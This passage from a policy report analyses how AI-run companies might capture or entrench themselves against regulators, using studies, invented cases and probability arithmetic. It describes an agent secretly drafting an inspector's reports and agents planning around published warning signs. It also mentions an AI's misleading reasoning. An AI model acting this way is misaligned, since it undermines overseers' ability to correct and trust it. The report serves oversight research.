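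They acknowledge that such a strict standard will miss some real capture. The standard is also stricter than the definition used so far, under which an organization must have brought about the shift but need not have intended it. Intent is especially hard to establish for an AI agent because its written reasoning can mislead, as Claude Mythos 5's did when it treated real people as characters in an exercise.

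An investigator can study why an AI agent acted by rerunning it, which is impossible with a person. Suppose an agent gave money to an institute that audits its company. The investigator could run copies of the agent 100 times in the same situation and 100 times with the institute auditing a different company. If the copies made the grant 70 times in the first case and 10 times in the second, the audit was evidently the main reason for it. The UK AI Security Institute replayed Mythos 5's attack in a similar way, but nobody seems to have used the method to study political activity. An agent that recognizes a replay may also behave differently.

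### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it isn't. Let *B* be a regulation's yearly benefit to the public, *K* its cost and *C* the loss from capture. Capture is strong if

*B* − *K* − *C* < 0

Suppose truck inspections prevent $100 million of harm a year and cost $60 million. If the trucking companies' influence reduces that benefit by $25 million, the public still gains $15 million a year and the capture is weak. If it reduces the benefit by $50 million, the public loses $10 million a year and would be better off with a new system or none. This example sets the minimum acceptable net benefit at zero, but Moss and Carpenter allow for a different minimum.

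Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. Finding some capture is therefore usually a reason to repair an agency rather than abolish it. They add that abolition can be what the industry wanted. They call industry influence that weakens rules or their enforcement "corrosive capture", and think it is now more common than the barriers to competitors that Stigler described.

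### Two studies of AI policy

Birhane and colleagues sorted the AI industry's tactics into 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Two researchers labeled each article. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The other 25 came from a collection that the team had deliberately filled with articles about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those 25 articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports, so the total depends heavily on how the team chose the articles.

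The labels also required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their choices, the two readers had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, as is normal. But some of the mechanisms need not influence an overseer, such as exaggerating what a product can do, complaining in public about unfair rules, and disregarding existing law on copyright and other matters.

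The study documents what the industry did, but it doesn't show that policy changed or that the industry caused the change, both of which Carpenter and Moss's standard requires. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show any effect on regulation. Their public summary describes the 249 instances as "cases fitting capture patterns", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for 249 cases of capture. The list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to where to look for capture. For example, it turned up ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry, and in four of them an official held a stake in a company while in office.

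In early 2024, Wei and colleagues asked experts who did not then work for developers of general-purpose AI what AI regulation should achieve. The experts named 14 different goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. This range of goals makes Carpenter and Moss's standard hard to apply to AI, because people who disagree about what the public interest requires will also disagree about whether policy has moved away from it.

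Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. In 15 interviews, they named agenda-setting as an important channel for that influence. One expert said that the focus on generated text and images lets uses such as policing and surveillance go ignored. The interviews are weak evidence about AI policy today, because the sample wasn't random and the opinions are nearly three years old, from before California passed SB 53.

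### Do safety rules protect big companies?

Wei and colleagues' interviewees mostly feared that industry would make the rules too weak, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. Other writers think the second danger is greater. The think tank R Street bases its argument on an old story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support such a law for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it closes the legal shops for a day. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and large developers to the bootleggers, because the developers gain from the rules even when the advocates are completely sincere.

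A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a company with $10 million. Reason's *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, acknowledging in 2018 that a large company has the resources to follow added rules and that a smaller one may struggle. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats capture as a reason not to create a central AI regulator.

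Critics on the right and the left object to AI companies helping to write the rules. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a current example. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls the bill self-serving and quotes Politico's description, under which the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. With thresholds that high, the bill looks more likely to be too lenient toward Anthropic than too harsh on its smaller rivals.

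How much a safety rule protects large companies from smaller competitors depends on whom it covers. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on large developers, so it adds little to a small company's costs. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the argument that safety rules favor large companies didn't apply to models that cost a billion dollars to train, presumably because following the rules would add little to that cost.

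R Street would rather have private bodies compete to set and enforce standards, and mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. That is a poor example, because Standard & Poor's ratings rose once the companies it rated began paying for them. The worry about large companies is still reasonable, but anyone who claims that a safety rule is captured should meet the same standard of proof as anyone who claims that industry has weakened one.

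### Five questions

Overseers often have to act before anyone can prove capture, just as police have to decide whom to question before they know who is guilty. The following questions are meant for that stage. This report derives them from research on companies, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Did a human principal authorize the act?
2. Is its target a market rule or the organization's own overseer?
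3. Did the organization disclose it?
4. Did it increase when scrutiny did?
5. Does it leave the organization harder to correct?

An owner has authorized an act only if the owner knew who would receive the money or help, and why. Someone who signs 200 approvals a week from the agent's one-line summaries has authorized very few of those acts. If nobody authorized an act, it may be a sign of drift, even if it turns out to be harmless.

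The target matters because a tax affects a company's earnings, while an inspector's budget affects whether anyone finds out how the company makes its money. Some targets affect both. For example, a bill limiting how often a truck can be inspected would reduce the whole industry's costs and also protect each company from its own inspectors.

A good test of openness is whether the overseer's superiors, and the people the overseer protects, could have learned about the act in time to object. Following the disclosure laws is a weaker test, because they probably don't cover an AI agent's messages.

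An organization attempting entrenchment may respond to scrutiny by lobbying well above the level that a model of expected spending predicts, or by becoming hostile toward critics. Neither is strong evidence by itself, since innocent companies also defend themselves when someone investigates them.

The most important test is whether an act makes the organization harder to correct, because that is what entrenchment means. An overseer can apply this test by imagining that it has to suspend the company's agent next month, then asking whose consent it would need, how long the suspension would take, and what the overseer would lose. People who disagree about the goals of AI policy may still agree that an inspector should be free to report what she finds. But some obstacles to correction are legitimate. For example, a company that openly asks the legislature for a right to appeal against closure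 is trying to make itself harder to shut down, and it may deserve that right.

### Three invented cases

Suppose Larkfield Freight, the invented trucking company run by AI agents, does three things in the same year.

Larkfield spends $2 million on a campaign against a proposed tax on truck mileage. Its owners approved the campaign, and its name is on every advertisement.

Larkfield's agent also gives $600,000 a year to a university institute that audits its self-driving software. The institute's total budget is $2 million. The payments began two months after the institute published a critical audit. The owners had approved a budget for charity but didn't choose the recipients. The institute lists the grant on its website.

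Finally, the agent offers a state inspector free help with her paperwork. It uses her notes to draft her inspection reports, including those on Larkfield, and this saves her a day a week. Neither her superiors nor Larkfield's owners know about the arrangement. The help began when her caseload grew, and nobody was looking at Larkfield especially closely at the time.

| Question | Campaign against the tax | Grant to the institute | Help for the inspector |
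| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did a human principal authorize it? | Yes | Only the charity budget | No |
| What is the target? | A market rule | An overseer | An overseer |
| Did the organization disclose it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it increase when scrutiny did? | No | Yes | No |
| Is Larkfield harder to correct? | No | Probably | Yes |

The campaign is ordinary political activity. It may still be bad for the public, for example if the tax would have paid for road repairs, but Larkfield's inspectors can do their work as before.

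The grant is harder to judge. Larkfield has honest reasons to pay for research on truck safety, and the critical audit may have persuaded the agent that such research needed more money. But the institute would lose 30% of its budget if Larkfield stopped paying, and listing the grant on a website doesn't change that. The terms of the grant matter more than the motive. If Larkfield paid five years in advance with no right to take the money back, or paid into a fund that someone else distributed, the institute would lose much less by publishing another critical audit. The institute could ask for such terms without accusing Larkfield of bad motives.

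The help for the inspector seems the most worrying of the three, even though it costs almost nothing and wouldn't show up in any model of lobbying spending. The agent may have offered it only because its developer trained it to be helpful. But Larkfield's agent now chooses the wording of the official findings about Larkfield, and after a year the inspector may be unable to handle her caseload without it. Her agency could keep the benefit by giving inspectors drafting software that the agency controls.

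Adding up the worrying answers would be a mistake. For example, the grant increased with scrutiny and the inspector's help did not, but that doesn't make the help safer than the grant.

### When the owners ordered it

Suppose Larkfield's owners tell the agent to send money through a nonprofit to support a legislator who has promised to halve the inspection agency's budget. The agent does exactly what its human principals authorized, so there is no drift, but the payment is still entrenchment because it makes Larkfield harder for a public overseer to correct. FirstEnergy's executives likewise knew where their company's money was going.

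In such a case, authorization shows who is responsible and therefore what might help. Retraining the agent would achieve little, because the owners could replace it with a model that obeys. Penalties would have to fall on the owners personally.

It also matters whose power over the company the act reduces, because owners can give up some of their own power but have no right to give up an inspector's. Suppose the owners sign a five-year contract with the agent's developer that makes the agent expensive to replace. The contract makes it harder for them to correct the company, but signing it is a business decision as long as they understood that effect and it doesn't hinder an inspector.

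The agent may also have suggested the plan and written the memo that persuaded the owners. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the idea was theirs. An investigator should check the company's records to find out who proposed the plan and what alternatives the owners saw.

### What two signs are worth

Some arithmetic shows how much an overseer can learn from such signs. All the rates here are invented. Suppose 2% of organizations are entrenching themselves. An unexplained rise in lobbying under scrutiny occurs in 60% of these and in 10% of ordinary organizations. Lobbying to cut the overseer's budget occurs in 40% of entrenching organizations and 2% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 organizations, the numbers would be:

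| Organizations | Entrenching | Ordinary | Share entrenching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Lobbying rose under scrutiny | 120 | 980 | 11% |
| Lobbying rose and targets the overseer's budget | 48 | about 20 | 71% |

The same result follows from multiplying the initial odds by how much more common each sign is among entrenching organizations:

(2 / 98) × (60 / 10) × (40 / 2) ≈ 2.4

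Odds of 2.4 to 1 equal a probability of 71%. The budget lobbying is stronger evidence of entrenchment than the rise in spending, even though fewer entrenching organizations do it, because ordinary organizations so rarely do it.

At 11%, about nine in ten suspected organizations are ordinary, so the overseer should do no more than read their records. At 71%, the overseer has good reason to investigate fully or send a second auditor. But nearly three in ten suspected organizations would still be innocent, which is too many to justify closing a company on these signs alone.

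The answer also depends on the initial assumption that 2% of organizations are entrenching themselves, a share nobody has measured. If the share were only 0.2%, an organization showing both signs would have a 19% chance of being one of them.

### When signs share a cause

The calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, so an ordinary organization whose lobbying has risen is no more likely than any other to lobby about the overseer's budget. This is doubtful, because if an agency investigates an innocent company unfairly, the company may both spend more on lobbying and complain to Congress about the agency.

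Suppose that 10% of the ordinary organizations whose lobbying rose also target the overseer's budget, while the rate among all ordinary organizations stays at 2%. Then 98 ordinary organizations show both signs instead of about 20. Since 48 entrenching organizations also show both signs, the probability that an organization with both signs is entrenching falls from 71% to 33%.

An overseer learns more from combining signs of entrenchment that have different innocent explanations. An unfair investigation could explain why a company lobbies against the agency's budget, but not why its agent has secretly been drafting the inspector's reports for a year.

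### Organizations that know the signs

The rates would also change if organizations knew what their overseers were looking for. An AI agent could read every published list of warning signs and plan around them. For example, it could spread its lobbying evenly over several years, have the owner sign everything, and disclose a grant deep in a long report.

If entrenching organizations learned to hide the signs well enough to show each one only as often as ordinary organizations do, seeing both signs would leave the overseer's estimate at its starting value of 2%. Seeing neither would also leave it at 2%. With the original rates, and treating the signs as independent, seeing neither would lower the estimate to about 0.6%.

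Overseers could keep some of the signs they look for secret and change them from time to time, although an agent that deals with many inspectors might work them out. They can also test how hard an organization is to correct. An agent can hide how it became hard to replace, but it will have more trouble hiding the difficulty from someone who tries to replace it. An owner could suspend the agent for a day without warning and see whether people or another model can run the company. A regulator could send an inspector from another region and compare her findings with the usual inspector's. An agent might cooperate with a suspension because it expects to return the next morning, so some suspensions should turn into real replacements.
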